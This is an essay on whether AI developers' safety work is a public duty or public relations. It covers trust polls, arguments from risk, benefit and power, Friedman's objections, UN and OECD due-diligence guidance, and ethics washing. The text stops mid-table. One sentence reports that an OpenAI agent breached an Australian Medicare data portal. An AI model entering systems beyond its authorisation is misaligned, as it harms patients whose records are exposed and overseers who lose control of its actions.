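# Corporate responsibility in AI governance: public duty or public relations?

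## What does it mean to call a company's safety work a duty or public relations?

Corporate responsibility in AI governance concerns what the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence owe to the public, and who, if anyone, can hold them to it. These companies test their own products for dangers, publish rules for themselves, pay outside researchers and advise governments on the laws that will bind them. They began much of this work before any law required it. Supporters see this work as firms taking responsibility for the risks they create, while critics see it as advertising.

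On 1 April 2026, an Australian minister and the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, signed an agreement that includes technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute. In the text, which the Australian Government (2026) published the same day, the parties describe it as a statement of intent, "not intended to have legal effect". To judge whether the agreement is a public obligation or publicity, one would have to know what Anthropic does differently because of it, and what happens to Anthropic if it stops. The signatures don't settle the question, and neither does the lack of legal force, since people keep many promises that no court would enforce.

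A paper of this kind is a *memorandum of understanding* (MOU), a signed statement of shared intentions that usually has no legal force. Anthropic is a *frontier developer*, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Australia is a *host country* for Anthropic, a country where a developer is not based but sells, hires, builds or otherwise affects people.

### The activities in dispute

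Some of the work happens mostly inside the company. In safety research, staff study how AI models fail and how to make them behave as intended, and publish some of their findings. In a *safety framework*, a developer publicly lists the dangers it tests for, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. Developers also share model access, which lets outsiders run their own tests, sometimes before the public can use the model. These outsiders often work for an *AI safety institute*, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain's is called the AI Security Institute.

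Other work puts money and people into the host country. A local office employs staff to sell, do research or deal with officials, and often does all three. Grants give money or computing time to universities, charities and independent researchers. Both may add to the country's *policy capacity*, its ability to understand, test and regulate AI without relying on the companies. They may also reduce it, if people who could have advised the government end up on a company's payroll.

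*Policy engagement* covers all of a company's dealings with lawmakers and officials, including testimony, lobbying, submissions, briefings and political spending. In testimony, company staff answer legislators' questions, usually in public. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, did this in Sydney on 6 October 2026. In lobbying, staff or hired agents try to persuade lawmakers and officials to write, change or drop a rule, and much of this happens out of public view.

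Any of these activities can start with a *voluntary commitment*, a public promise that no law requires and no outside body can enforce. The term describes the promise rather than the activity, so if a parliament later makes safety frameworks compulsory, a company may go on publishing much the same document, but doing so will no longer be voluntary.

### Motive, conduct and accountability

Arguments about whether a company's safety work is "genuine" tend to conflate three questions: why the company acts, what it does, and who can hold it accountable. Answering one does little to answer the others.

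A company does not have a single motive for its safety work. In the Australian agreement, Anthropic commits itself to upholding the country's laws and values "so as to maintain strong social licence for investment". *Social licence* is public acceptance of a company's activity, beyond its legal permission to operate. The company therefore signed a text that gives a commercial reason for the commitment, but this does not show that the reason is the only one. A researcher at the company may worry about catastrophic accidents while a colleague in finance worries about planning approval for a data centre, and both may have wanted the same clause. Even where one motive dominates, outsiders have little evidence of it, because an insincere executive has every reason to use the same words as a sincere one.

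Conduct is easier to establish than motive, at least in principle. An outsider can check whether a company ran a test before release, or when it told the government about a breach, without knowing the company's motives. Much of the evidence is on the company's own servers, though, so the outsider may need access to it.

*Accountability* means that a company must explain its conduct to an outside body that can impose consequences. A regulator that can demand documents and then levy a fine meets both conditions. A journalist can embarrass a company but can't compel an answer. Customers can hurt a company by leaving, but it doesn't have to tell them what went wrong. A parliamentary hearing comes closer, though the company may still have some say over the terms. Pearlman reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the Sydney hearing and sent Kwon instead.

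The opposite of accountability here is *display*, meaning governance activity that improves a company's reputation without constraining what it does. Even a company whose staff sincerely believe in its safety framework is engaged in display if the framework never stops them from doing anything and they can rewrite it whenever it would.

The table below sets motive against accountability. The cases are hypothetical, because only an invented case comes with its motive known.

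| | An outside body can impose consequences | No outside body can impose consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Mainly civic motive** | Leaders who fear an accident sign a contract that lets an independent tester delay a release. | A founder sincerely promises to halt training if tests find a serious danger. The board can drop the promise next year. |
| **Mainly selfish motive** | A company reports a breach within days because the law fines late reporters. | A company opens a "safety office" to win goodwill before a planning decision, and promises nothing about what the office will do. |

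The public may well get more from the company that is afraid of the fine than from the founder, who is probably the most admirable person in the table. The company's conduct is useful even though its motive is selfish, because the government learns about the breach and can warn whoever needs warning. The founder's promise lasts only until the founder leaves the job, or until a rival pulls ahead and investors start asking questions, and nobody outside the company has standing to object if the promise is dropped.

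Motive still matters, because no rule covers every case and no inspector sees everything. In those gaps, what the company wants will largely decide what it does, and a company that complies only out of fear has a reason to look for them. Accountability isn't enough by itself either, because it also matters what the company is accountable for. A law could require every developer to publish a safety framework, with heavy fines for lateness, and still let companies fill the document with platitudes. They would then be accountable, but only for publishing something hardly worth having.

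Safety work can be both a duty and public relations, as when a company does what it owes and then issues a press release about it. Calling the work a duty means that the company owes it, while calling it public relations describes what it does for the company's image, or what somebody hoped it would do. A duty can also exist without anyone being able to enforce it, as most moral duties do. Companies ought to worry about the narrower charge that they owe the public something, take credit for providing it, and have arranged matters so that nobody can enforce the obligation.

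### Terms for the gap between promise and practice

Critics accuse companies of *ethics washing* when they use talk of ethics or safety to avoid criticism or regulation. *Safety washing* is the variant about AI safety. *Competing visions of ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) contrasts a "reputational asset" with a "binding constraint", a distinction that depends on what the talk does. The everyday accusation usually adds that the company talks this way *in order to* escape regulation, so the critic has to prove a motive. Often the critic doesn't need that extra claim, because it is already a fair complaint that the talk constrains nothing.

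*Decoupling* is a gap between an organisation's formal policies and its daily practice. For example, a safety framework may require a certain test before every release, but a team skips it to meet a deadline. This can happen without any intent to deceive, and the people who wrote the policy may not even know about it. Decoupling is therefore different from ethics washing, though the two can look identical from outside. It can become ethics washing if managers learn about the gap and leave the policy on the website.

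A *costly signal* is an act that shows commitment because an uncommitted company would find it too expensive to copy. A large office in Sydney is expensive, but a company that cared only about Australian sales might open one anyway, so the office is weak evidence of a commitment to safety. Giving a regulator the power to delay a product would be better evidence, because it may cost a careful company very little and a careless one a great deal.

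*Regulatory capture* occurs when regulation comes to serve the industry it was meant to restrain. This can happen without bribery. Officials who have no other source of expertise will ask the companies how the technology works and what rules would be practical, and may gradually come to see the problem as the companies do. That is one reason policy capacity matters. It is also why we can't conclude much from a company's call for regulation until we have read the rules it is asking for.

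### What the public thinks of the companies

Surveys about trust in several countries in 2026 produced poor results for the AI industry. OAIC's *Australians more concerned about privacy as trust in AI languishes, survey finds* (2026), a release from Australia's national privacy regulator, reports that just 4% of respondents there considered AI companies worthy of trust. The survey sampled 1,511 people, and the results came out on 28 May, according to Cyber Daily's *Australians' faith in AI is almost non-existent* (2026). In the same survey, 74% trusted health service providers, 68% trusted government agencies and 3% trusted social media companies (OIC Queensland, 2026). The survey was about privacy, so respondents were probably thinking more about their personal data than about dangerous models, and the 4% doesn't measure their opinion of safety work.

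A more direct question produced similar results in the United States. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of US adults released on 30 September, found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 24% had some or a lot. In Britain, Hale (2026) reported in October that three in five people were not fans of the big AI firms, in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. But YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* shows that tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular than AI companies.

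One Australian poll came close to asking whether safety work is sincere. For Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), Talbot Mills Research asked 2,010 adults online between 20 and 28 January which of two descriptions better fitted the companies that develop AI. Sixty-two per cent thought the companies were more likely "pursuing profits at any cost", without much regard for misuse, and 28% thought they were probably working hard on guardrails. The split was 54% to 34% among people under 30 and 70% to 19% among those aged 60 and over. The sponsor campaigns for regulation, and the wording deserves some suspicion because each option combines a motive with a kind of conduct. Neither option fitted respondents who held the plausible view that companies build guardrails *because* they want profits.

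A simpler question shows how much the wording matters. In the same January poll, 46% of Australians said the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, and 21% were unsure. In March the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, got 64% on a similar question, up from 52% in 2024, according to its *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). Property Update gives the sample as 2,013 people. In Lowy's poll, 98% of respondents chose one of the two options, which may explain much of the difference between the polls. The rise within Lowy's own series is better evidence than either level. By November the figure was 65%, barely changed from March, according to Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026).

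People are clearer about wanting someone outside the companies to be in charge. Quinnipiac University Poll found 86% of Americans in favour of making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults between 16 June and 19 July, 68% said government had done too little to regulate AI, including 58% of Republicans. *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in May that, of more than 2,300 Australians surveyed, 44% had little or no trust that people would use AI responsibly and 85% backed government oversight. These answers are about accountability, and a respondent can give them without any opinion on whether executives mean well.

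Few people follow the institutions that might supply it, though. Only 9% of the Australians in the Safe AI Campaign survey had heard of the recent announcements about the AI Safety Institute or the National AI Plan. A company that signs an agreement with such an institute can expect some favourable coverage that day but little public interest in the results.

Distrust nevertheless has practical consequences for the companies. In UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026), published on 14 September, 65% of 1,000 US respondents opposed an AI data centre in their own community and 11% supported one. Opponents' reasons included general distrust of AI and its makers. This is roughly what it means to lack a social licence, since a developer may have its permits and still be unwanted by the neighbours. Pearlman describes OpenAI and Anthropic as seeking that licence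 in Australia for data centres and research labs. Low trust thus gives a developer a commercial reason to make its systems safer and let outsiders check them, but also a commercial reason to merely appear to have done so. If the Australian 4% rose to 40%, the cause could be better conduct or better advertising, and the figure alone would not show which.

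## Do AI developers owe duties to the public of a country where they operate?

A company owes someone a duty when its failure to act would wrong that person and give them a fair complaint. Public demand alone doesn't establish such a duty. Most people in the polls want someone outside the AI companies to be in charge of them, but people also want cheaper housing, and no particular builder owes it to them. Whether developers owe duties to the public of a host country depends on arguments that business ethicists were having long before chatbots existed.

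### Why developers might owe something

The simplest argument starts from danger.

1. Anyone who exposes others to a serious risk without their consent owes them reasonable care, and repair if harm results.
2. Frontier developers expose people in host countries to serious risks, and most of those people have not consented.
3. So developers owe those people reasonable care, and repair if harm results.

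The first premise needs the word "reasonable". Drivers expose pedestrians to a risk of death without asking permission. We tolerate this because drivers pass a test, carry insurance and obey speed limits, and because most pedestrians also spend part of their week in a car. AI models have benefits too, but developers are subject to fewer rules of that kind, and the people at risk may not be the ones who benefit. The second premise seems right about consent. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Customers at least click through the terms of service, but patients whose records are on a government server do not.

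It is harder to say how small a risk must be before it creates no duty at all. Suppose a model exposes each person in a country of 27 million to a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm each year. No individual has much to complain about in advance, since most of us accept greater risks for a day out. Yet the developer should expect about 27 victims a year. The risk is therefore much harder to justify if we add up everyone's complaints than if we weigh each one separately. On either view, the developer is better placed than anyone to estimate the risk, so it owes people at least an effort to find out whether it is one in a million or one in a thousand.

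The developer owes this duty to each person it endangers, regardless of citizenship, even in a country where it has never earned any revenue.

A different argument appeals to what the company takes.

1. A company that takes substantial benefits from a country owes a fair return.
2. Developers take revenue, data, power, water and trained staff from host countries.
3. They have not already made a fair return by paying for these things.
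4. So they still owe something.

The argument that AI developers owe the public something in return for the benefits they receive assumes that they haven't already paid for those benefits. This premise is hard to establish, and people who make the argument often leave it out. Subscribers get a service for their money, engineers get salaries, and utilities charge for what they supply. If all those prices are fair, the developer owes nothing more on this argument, so its supporters have to find cases where the price is missing or too low. Many people whose writing went into training data received nothing for it. A data centre may raise its neighbours' electricity prices, or use water at a price that ignores a drought. Public universities train engineers on the understanding that employers will later pay tax, and that understanding fails if an employer books its profits elsewhere. These debts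 could be real, but they are mostly debts of money owed to writers, ratepayers and the treasury, and it isn't obvious how a company could settle them through other activities, such as safety seminars.

Some scholars start instead from the power that large companies hold. In 2005 Matten and Crane, in *Corporate citizenship*, gave a precise meaning to a phrase that writers had stretched over all sorts of corporate good works. They defined it as the administration of social, civil and political rights that governments conventionally grant and protect. On this definition, a mining company that runs the only clinic in a district is administering a social right. Scherer and Palazzo (2007), in *Toward a Political Conception of Corporate Responsibility*, described the firm as a political actor, drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of democracy. Four years later Scherer and Palazzo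 (2011), in *The new political role of business in a globalized world*, argued that globalisation had undone the old division of labour in which firms seek profits and states provide public goods. Applied to AI, their line of thought gives this argument:

1. Whoever exercises government-like power over people takes on some of a government's responsibilities to them.
2. Frontier developers exercise such power, for instance when they decide which dangers to test for and how much risk is acceptable.
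3. So developers take on some of those responsibilities, such as explaining their decisions and hearing objections.

Matten and Crane's definition quickly drew a reply in the same journal, *Corporate Citizenship; An idea whose time has not come* (2005), which credits them with exposing loose thinking but disputes their alternative. One difficulty is that a description of what companies do can support opposite conclusions about what they should do. If a company is doing a government's work, perhaps it should do that work responsibly or hand it back.

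*Managing for Political Corporate Social Responsibility* (Scherer, Rasche and colleagues, 2016) defines political responsibility more narrowly, as companies providing public goods where public authorities are "unable or unwilling" to do so. In economics, a public good is one that nobody can be shut out of and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Protection from an AI-assisted epidemic would qualify. Australia has courts, regulators and a parliament, so it is "unable" only in the limited sense that developers know things about their unreleased models that officials don't. Most safety work also differs from the mining company's clinic. The clinic adds something that the district lacked, whereas a developer that tests its own model is reducing a danger it created, like a factory that filters its smoke. Much safety work therefore belongs under the argument from risk, and the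 language of political responsibility makes it sound more generous than it is.

Companies tend to prefer the argument from social licence, which says that they need public acceptance to operate, can keep it only by behaving responsibly, and so ought to behave responsibly. This gives a company a self-interested reason to behave well, but doesn't show that it owes good behaviour to anyone. It is also doubtful that only good behaviour keeps the licence, since advertising may also keep it, and tobacco companies are still in business despite their unpopularity.

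Palazzo and Scherer (2006), in *Corporate Legitimacy as Deliberation*, offer a better version of the social licence argument. They think it is no longer enough for a company to obey national law, meet settled expectations and assume that everyone gains from business. They propose a shift to *moral legitimacy*, which a company has to win through public discussion. On this view people are entitled to a company's reasons, and any goodwill that results is a by-product. But that entitlement needs a basis, which has to be the risk the company imposes or the power it holds, so social licence gives a company a motive to do its duty more than it creates the duty.

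### Why they might not

The economist Milton Friedman wrote the best-known attack on this whole way of thinking. As Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, sees it:

1. Executives are employees of a company's owners and should run it as the owners wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom.
2. Executives who sacrifice profit to a social cause spend other people's money, because shareholders earn less, customers pay more or staff take lower wages.
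3. To take people's money for public purposes and decide how to spend it is to tax and govern, which only officials chosen through a political process should do.
4. So executives should not pursue social causes at the company's expense.

He adds two practical doubts. Executives know how to make and sell a product, but they aren't chosen for their expertise on problems such as inflation. Shareholders may also fire them if they do spend the money. The doubt about expertise is weaker for AI safety because a developer knows its own models better than anyone else does, though that knowledge doesn't make it an expert on how much risk Australians should accept.

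Friedman's own conditions for business include competing "without deception or fraud". A developer that publishes a safety framework to reassure customers and then ignores it breaks that condition, even if shareholders benefit. Critics of safety washing could also cite his remark that companies engage in "hypocritical window dressing" when they present self-interested spending as social responsibility. He says he can't summon much indignation about it, but he admires owners who reject such tactics "as approaching fraud".

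Friedman's "ethical custom" does not seem to include a general duty to avoid harm, since one of his examples of spending other people's money is a company that cuts pollution by more than the law requires or its own interests justify. Anyone who thinks developers have duties beyond the law has to say that he is wrong about this. If a company saves a million dollars by polluting a river, it pushes that cost onto the people downstream. The shareholders had no claim to the money, so an executive who buys a filter is not taxing them. Friedman praises markets because people in them can do good "only at their own expense", and it is hard to see why they should be able to do harm at someone else's expense.

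He also grants that owners may want something other than profit, as the founders of a hospital do. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns. Its investors have little reason to complain that they are being taxed when it spends money on that benefit.

The philosopher R. Edward Freeman rejects Friedman's first premise. In stakeholder theory, which he set out in a 1984 book, a company's stakeholders are all the groups and individuals who can affect its aims or are affected by its pursuit of them, and managers should run it with all of them in view. The public of a host country would certainly count. But almost everyone on earth may be a stakeholder in a frontier developer, and the theory has no formula for deciding between them when their interests conflict. Boise State University's textbook chapter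 *Who is Milton Friedman, and why are his views on social responsibility* warns that the contrast between the two men may be exaggerated. Friedman accepts that a big employer in a small town may pay for amenities, or even for better local government, if this serves the company in the long run, so the two positions differ over spending that never pays for itself.

Another objection applies even when shareholders are glad to pay. Decisions about how much danger a public should bear belong to people whom that public can remove from office. Australians can't vote out a developer's board, so a company that takes up civic duties is making decisions that belong to someone else. Hussain and Moriarty (2018), in *Accountable to Whom?*, make a version of this objection to Palazzo and Scherer's model, which they argue lets companies hold others to account when it should hold companies to account. They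 would remove business from any policymaking role and leave that role to political NGOs and other organisations that meet a test of political representativeness. Their complaint is that competition constantly pushes companies to argue for whatever policy raises profits, whether or not it serves the common good. Giving all participants an equal voice would limit companies' power but wouldn't remove that pressure.

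I think this is a sound objection to companies that govern, but most of the duties in dispute don't involve governing. A developer that gives its test results to a regulator leaves the decision with the regulator, who can then make it with better information. The difficult case is the period before any law exists. For now, the company has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. It can't avoid that choice by staying out of politics, since releasing the model and withholding it are both choices. But it can publish its reasons, and it can avoid obstructing legislators who want to take over the decision.

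The last objection is that if duties come from exposure to risk, the Australian public has no special claim on a developer, because everybody is exposed. A model released in California can help a criminal in Lagos as easily as one in Sydney. This seems right, but the developer would still owe Australians what it owes everyone else. Australians can also have a special claim for other reasons, for example if the developer builds a data centre in Australia or its system does damage there.

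The objection does expose a problem of resources. A developer can publish one test report for the whole world, but it can't send a team to brief every government every month. In their notes, Hussain and Moriarty ask whether a company's home state, its host state or some other state should oversee its political activity. They suggest that Palazzo and Scherer would probably assign oversight to every state that the company's decision affects, but they don't pursue the question further. In practice, a developer can owe everyone the duties that take little extra work to extend, such as publishing reports, but duties that take much more work, such as regular briefings, need some further reason for picking out one country.

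### What the United Nations and the OECD expect

Governments have already set out something close to the argument from risk in the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). The principles have three pillars. States have a duty to protect people from human rights abuses by others, including companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means they should avoid infringing them and address any harm they are involved in. People who suffer harm should have access to an effective remedy, through courts or otherwise.

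The UN's distinction between the "duty" of states and the "responsibility" of companies came out of a failed attempt to bind companies directly under international law. In *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, UN special representative Ruggie (2011) recalls that an earlier UN draft would have given companies the same range of duties as states. Business groups and human rights advocates fought over it, few governments supported it, and the UN's human rights commission declined to act. Ruggie's version creates no new obligations in international law. It describes a standard of conduct that society expects of every company, wherever it operates and regardless of what the local government can or will enforce.

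To meet that standard, companies carry out *due diligence*, a continuing process for finding and dealing with the harm they may do to people. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* reports that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, published a version for AI on 19 February 2026. The OECD divides the process into six steps, and most of the detail in the list below comes from the UN text. Suppose a developer is about to release an agent, a model that can act on websites by itself, to customers in Australia.

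1. **Adopt a policy.** Senior leaders approve a public commitment and build it into budgets, staff incentives and lobbying.
2. **Look for harm.** Before release, and again after any major change, staff work out who could suffer and how. They consult people who might be affected, such as patients' groups. Dangers to the company alone are not enough.
3. **Act on the findings.** If the agent itself would do the harm, the developer prevents it. If the developer would only contribute, it stops contributing and uses its influence on the others involved. If its sole link to the harm is a business partner, it presses the partner and considers ending the relationship. The most severe harms come first, along with those that delay would make irreversible.
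4. **Check the results.** Staff measure whether the fixes worked, using evidence from outside the company as well as inside.
5. **Report.** The developer publishes enough for outsiders to judge whether its response was adequate, within the limits of legitimate commercial secrecy. Where severe harm is possible, it reports formally.
6. **Put things right.** If the agent does cause harm, the developer provides a remedy or cooperates in one, which may mean an apology, compensation or a guarantee that it won't happen again.

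A company could follow all six steps and still make a bad decision, because the steps don't define how much risk is too much. They also fit some harms better than others. A leaked medical record is a privacy matter with a victim who can complain. When there is a small chance of a catastrophe, a company can't identify the victims and consult them beforehand, even though the risk would rank near the top under the UN's tests of severity, which are scale, scope and whether anyone can undo the damage.

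Under the UN text, companies may also do other things to support human rights, such as giving a grant to a university, but this "does not offset a failure to respect human rights" in their operations.

The OECD's *Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises* (2023), which governments first adopted in 1976, are broader, covering disclosure, labour, the environment, bribery, consumers, competition, technology and tax as well as human rights. Several provisions seem to fit AI developers well. Products should not pose an unreasonable risk to consumers' health or safety, even in "foreseeable improper use or misuse". Companies should be transparent in their lobbying and should not seek exemptions from safety rules beyond those the law already contemplates. They should follow the spirit of tax law as well as its letter. They should also encourage local capacity building and, when appropriate, employ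 people from the host country in scientific and technical work. The wording on local development is softer, since capacity building need only be "consistent with the need for sound commercial practice", and companies need form ties with local universities only where these are relevant to commercial objectives.

Each adhering government must set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and provides a forum for discussing them. *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, from Australia's office (AusNCP), calls the OECD's 2026 guidance the most comprehensive of its kind. *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, from the campaign network OECD Watch, describes the guidance as useful but says that the final text fails to identify many of AI's human and environmental risks. Ingrams's *The 2023 Update of the OECD Guidelines sets Stronger Standards for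 Companies* argues that the revised Guidelines ask more of companies but expect little of governments. If so, this weakness matters, because almost all the binding obligations in these documents fall on governments.

| Provision | Addressed to | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Protect people from abuse by companies | States | Binding under existing human rights law |
| Respect human rights and carry out due diligence | Companies | Not binding in itself, though national law may require the same conduct |
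| Give victims access to a remedy | States, with cooperation from companies | Part of the state's duty to protect; companies' own complaint schemes are voluntary |
| Follow the OECD Guidelines and AI guidance | Companies | Voluntary |
| Promote the Guidelines and run a National Contact Point | Adhering governments | Binding |

An Australian who thinks a developer has ignored the Guidelines can raise the matter with an office that the government must maintain, though the Guidelines are voluntary for companies.

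### What counts as operating in a country?

The UN's standard applies to companies "wherever they operate", and the OECD addresses those "operating in or from" its adherents' territories. Both phrases were easy to apply when a company's operations were mines and factories. They are harder to apply to a frontier AI developer, which might train a model in Texas, run it in Ireland and sell it to a customer in Toronto, whose AI agent then breaks into a server in Sydney. Or the developer might have no staff, customers or property in Australia, but publish a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, for anyone in Perth to download.

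A company could be said to operate wherever it has an office, has customers, uses land and power, or affects people through its products. I doubt that we need to choose, because each argument for duties implies its own test. People whom a model endangers have a claim because of the danger, whether or not the company has an office near them. Under the argument from taking, a company's duties depend on the revenue, data and infrastructure it gets from a country, so it owes little to a country where it has no customers or data centres, however exposed the people there are. Under the argument from power, a company has duties wherever its decisions in effect settle matters that a government would normally settle.

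Responsibility under the UN text also seems to depend on effects, since it covers harm that a company causes, contributes to or is directly linked to through its business relationships. A sensible limit is harm that the developer could foresee, including dangers it could have found by looking. It can't owe Australia a warning about a danger that it had no way of discovering.

An office in Sydney does little to create a company's duty to Australians, but it may matter a good deal for enforcement because it gives the authorities people to summon and a business to fine. Under the Guidelines, the parts of a multinational located in a country are subject to that country's laws. A company with no presence in Australia may owe Australians just as much, but an Australian court would find it harder to enforce the duty. The company's home government could step in. According to the UN, international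 human rights law does not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad, or forbid them to if they have a recognised basis for jurisdiction.

### A ladder of duties

The arguments support some duties much better than others. The table runs from the least contested to the most.

| Duty | What a developer would do | Main support | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the law | Follow privacy, safety and tax law | Every argument, including Friedman's | Which country's law applies |
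| Avoid harm | Test a model, and fix or withhold it if it is too dangerous | Risk; the UN's responsibility to respect | How much risk is acceptable where the law is silent |
| Warn | Tell a government or the people affected about a specific danger or breach | Risk | How certain the danger must be |
| Disclose | Publish test methods, results and incidents as a matter of routine | Risk and power; Friedman's ban on deception, in part | Trade secrets and security |
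| Answer questions | Respond to questions that others choose | Power; moral legitimacy | Whose questions, among so many countries |
| Build local capacity | Fund or train people who can assess AI independently | Taking without fair return; the OECD Guidelines | Whether companies or taxes should pay |

Friedman's ban on deception stops a company from lying about a danger, but silence is not always deception, and he does not suggest that a company must volunteer bad news. The argument from risk does require disclosure. If officials could protect people once they knew of a danger, a developer that keeps quiet makes the harm worse for people it has already put at risk. The OECD sets out something close to a duty to warn, though a voluntary one. It asks companies to have ways of reporting serious environmental and health damage immediately, and to cooperate with authorities against serious threats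 to public safety from the use of their products.

Full routine disclosure is harder to defend, because a detailed account of how a model could help someone make a weapon might itself help someone make one. That risk is a reason to send some results to a government laboratory instead of publishing them online, but it hardly justifies withholding them from everyone.

Disclosure differs from answering questions because the company chooses what to cover. It can publish hundreds of pages and leave out the one test that a senator would have asked about. The argument from risk gives some support for a duty to answer, since people in danger need to know more than the company thinks to tell them. The argument from power supports it more strongly, because if a developer in effect decides what risks a public will run, members of that public are entitled to ask why. The number of countries makes this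 duty hard to fulfill. A developer might reasonably answer through shared institutions, or give priority to places where it has a large presence or has done damage, so long as people in small countries still have someone to ask.

Local capacity is at the top because its support is weakest and the objections to it are strongest. It goes beyond what the UN's responsibility to respect requires. The argument from taking shows at most that some companies owe some countries money, which an elected government could collect as tax and spend on its own experts, who would then owe the company nothing. A company that pays for the experts directly may also end up choosing them, as Hussain and Moriarty would fear. The best argument for the duty is the one from risk. If nobody in a country can understand a developer's warnings or check its disclosures, the developer has met those duties only formally,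 and it may have to help create an audience that can use them. That justifies a contribution, preferably one the company doesn't control. It wouldn't justify much of what companies offer as local capacity building, and a government that wants more can ask for it openly, as Australia has begun to do in its published expectations.

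## How can an outsider tell accountability from display?

A developer that takes its duties seriously and one that ignores them may publish much the same safety framework, because a careless company can easily copy a careful one's wording. An outsider therefore needs evidence that a careless company would struggle to produce. Critics of the technology industry have spent years explaining why company documents don't meet that standard. Economists have a simple way to identify evidence that would, and there are unusually good records of what happened when the chemical industry, which was also distrusted, supervised itself.

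### How governance becomes display

Wagner argued in *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018) that governments which can't or won't regulate a technology turn to ethics as the easy option, and that this suits companies too. One of his examples is a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who repeatedly told a conference how ethically the company was acting. By Wagner's account, she took no responsibility for a scandal over sharing 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, and blamed the British government instead.

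Wagner thought public bodies were making a similar mistake. In 2018 the European Commission was planning AI ethics guidelines that drew on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The charter was already law, so the Commission could have called for companies to follow it. The guidelines would instead treat legal rights as values that companies might choose to respect. The Commission hinted at stricter rules later but didn't say what would trigger them, so it seemed companies would have to violate the values often and publicly before anyone made them binding. But the EU passed a binding AI Act in 2024, which suggests that the talk of ethics at most delayed regulation.

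Critics can also take the accusation of ethics washing too far. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, complains that some have started to treat moral philosophy itself as a façade, or as an ivory-tower pastime that competes with political organising. She argues that ethics is a method of inquiry, and that someone using it may well conclude that a company's ethics board is worthless. Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, accepts the distinction between ethics and its misuse but asks why ethics has done so little to resist that misuse. He partly blames the habit of writing lists of abstract principles, which a company can adopt without changing anything. He cites a controlled study in which ethical guidelines had no effect on how software engineers behaved.

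He proposes starting with particular cases instead. He takes the idea partly from Jonsen and Toulmin, who served on an American commission on research ethics in the 1970s and noticed that their colleagues usually agreed about what to do in a specific case but disagreed when they turned to principles. Similarly, an outsider can learn much more from an account of the last time a developer's staff wanted to delay a release, who opposed them and who won, than from the developer's declared commitment to "responsible deployment".

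The idea of decoupling goes back to the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations adopt the policies and offices society expects of them to look legitimate, while their daily work carries on much as before. Suppose investors and governments expect every AI developer to have a safety committee, so a developer sets one up. The committee meets each month and writes thoughtful minutes, while the product team chooses release dates as it always has. The press release about the committee could be entirely true, so an outsider would discover the problem only by comparing the committee's minutes with the product releases.

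### What company documents can and can't show

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) is the most detailed recent reading of the documents. The researchers searched the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 relevant results for each company. The 75 documents, collected by July 2025, were 38 updates, 28 opinion pieces and nine help or research pages. The researchers then used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how language gives some people authority and leaves others out. Two of them coded sample documents separately and compared results to develop a shared list of themes, which one of them then applied to the whole set.

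They found that the companies divided responsibility for safety among themselves, their users, governments and civil society, but rarely explained who would face consequences when a model did harm. The companies also tended to want limited regulation. Anthropic asked for rules "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. Anthropic compared its safety tests to the monitoring of nuclear power stations and the flight-testing of aircraft. Those industries have inspectors who can shut a reactor or ground a plane, so the comparison, if taken seriously, is a reason to want similar inspectors for AI.

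Some of the other interpretations are less secure. OpenAI wrote that it can learn only so much about a system in a laboratory, and De and colleagues think that such statements give companies leeway to fail. They may, but the statement is also true, and a conscientious engineer would make it. Google wrote that leaving the standards for some contentious uses of AI to companies would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues argue that by treating those uses as exceptions, Google strengthened its authority over everything else. If inviting regulation and resisting it both build a company's authority, it is hard to see what the company could write that would count in its favour.

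De and colleagues acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and that, without internal documents, their study is mainly about how companies communicate. These limits matter most for the finding about accountability. A company's contract with an outside tester might set out exactly what happens after a failure, even if the company's website never mentions those terms. Or the website might describe a strict procedure that nobody follows.

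Counting words involves less interpretation but has the same limit. Wilfley and colleagues examined 424 articles from OpenAI's website and found that only 16, or 3.8%, used "ethics" or a related word. In 2024 the articles contained 687 uses of "safe" or "safety" and seven of "ethics". OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "ethics and safety", but only seven of those used the word "ethics" in the text. The article that used it most was about a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word. These figures are good evidence about OpenAI's vocabulary but weak evidence about its conduct, because a company could start behaving better while it stopped talking about ethics.

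### Which acts are worth believing?

If words are poor evidence, an outsider can look for costly signals. As a hypothetical example, call a developer "committed" if it would hold back a dangerous model even at the expense of sales. Suppose a reputation for safety is worth 10 units of profit, and a company can try to earn it either by publishing a safety framework or by giving an outside tester a veto over its releases.

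| | Value of the reputation | Cost to a committed company | Cost to an uncommitted company | Result |
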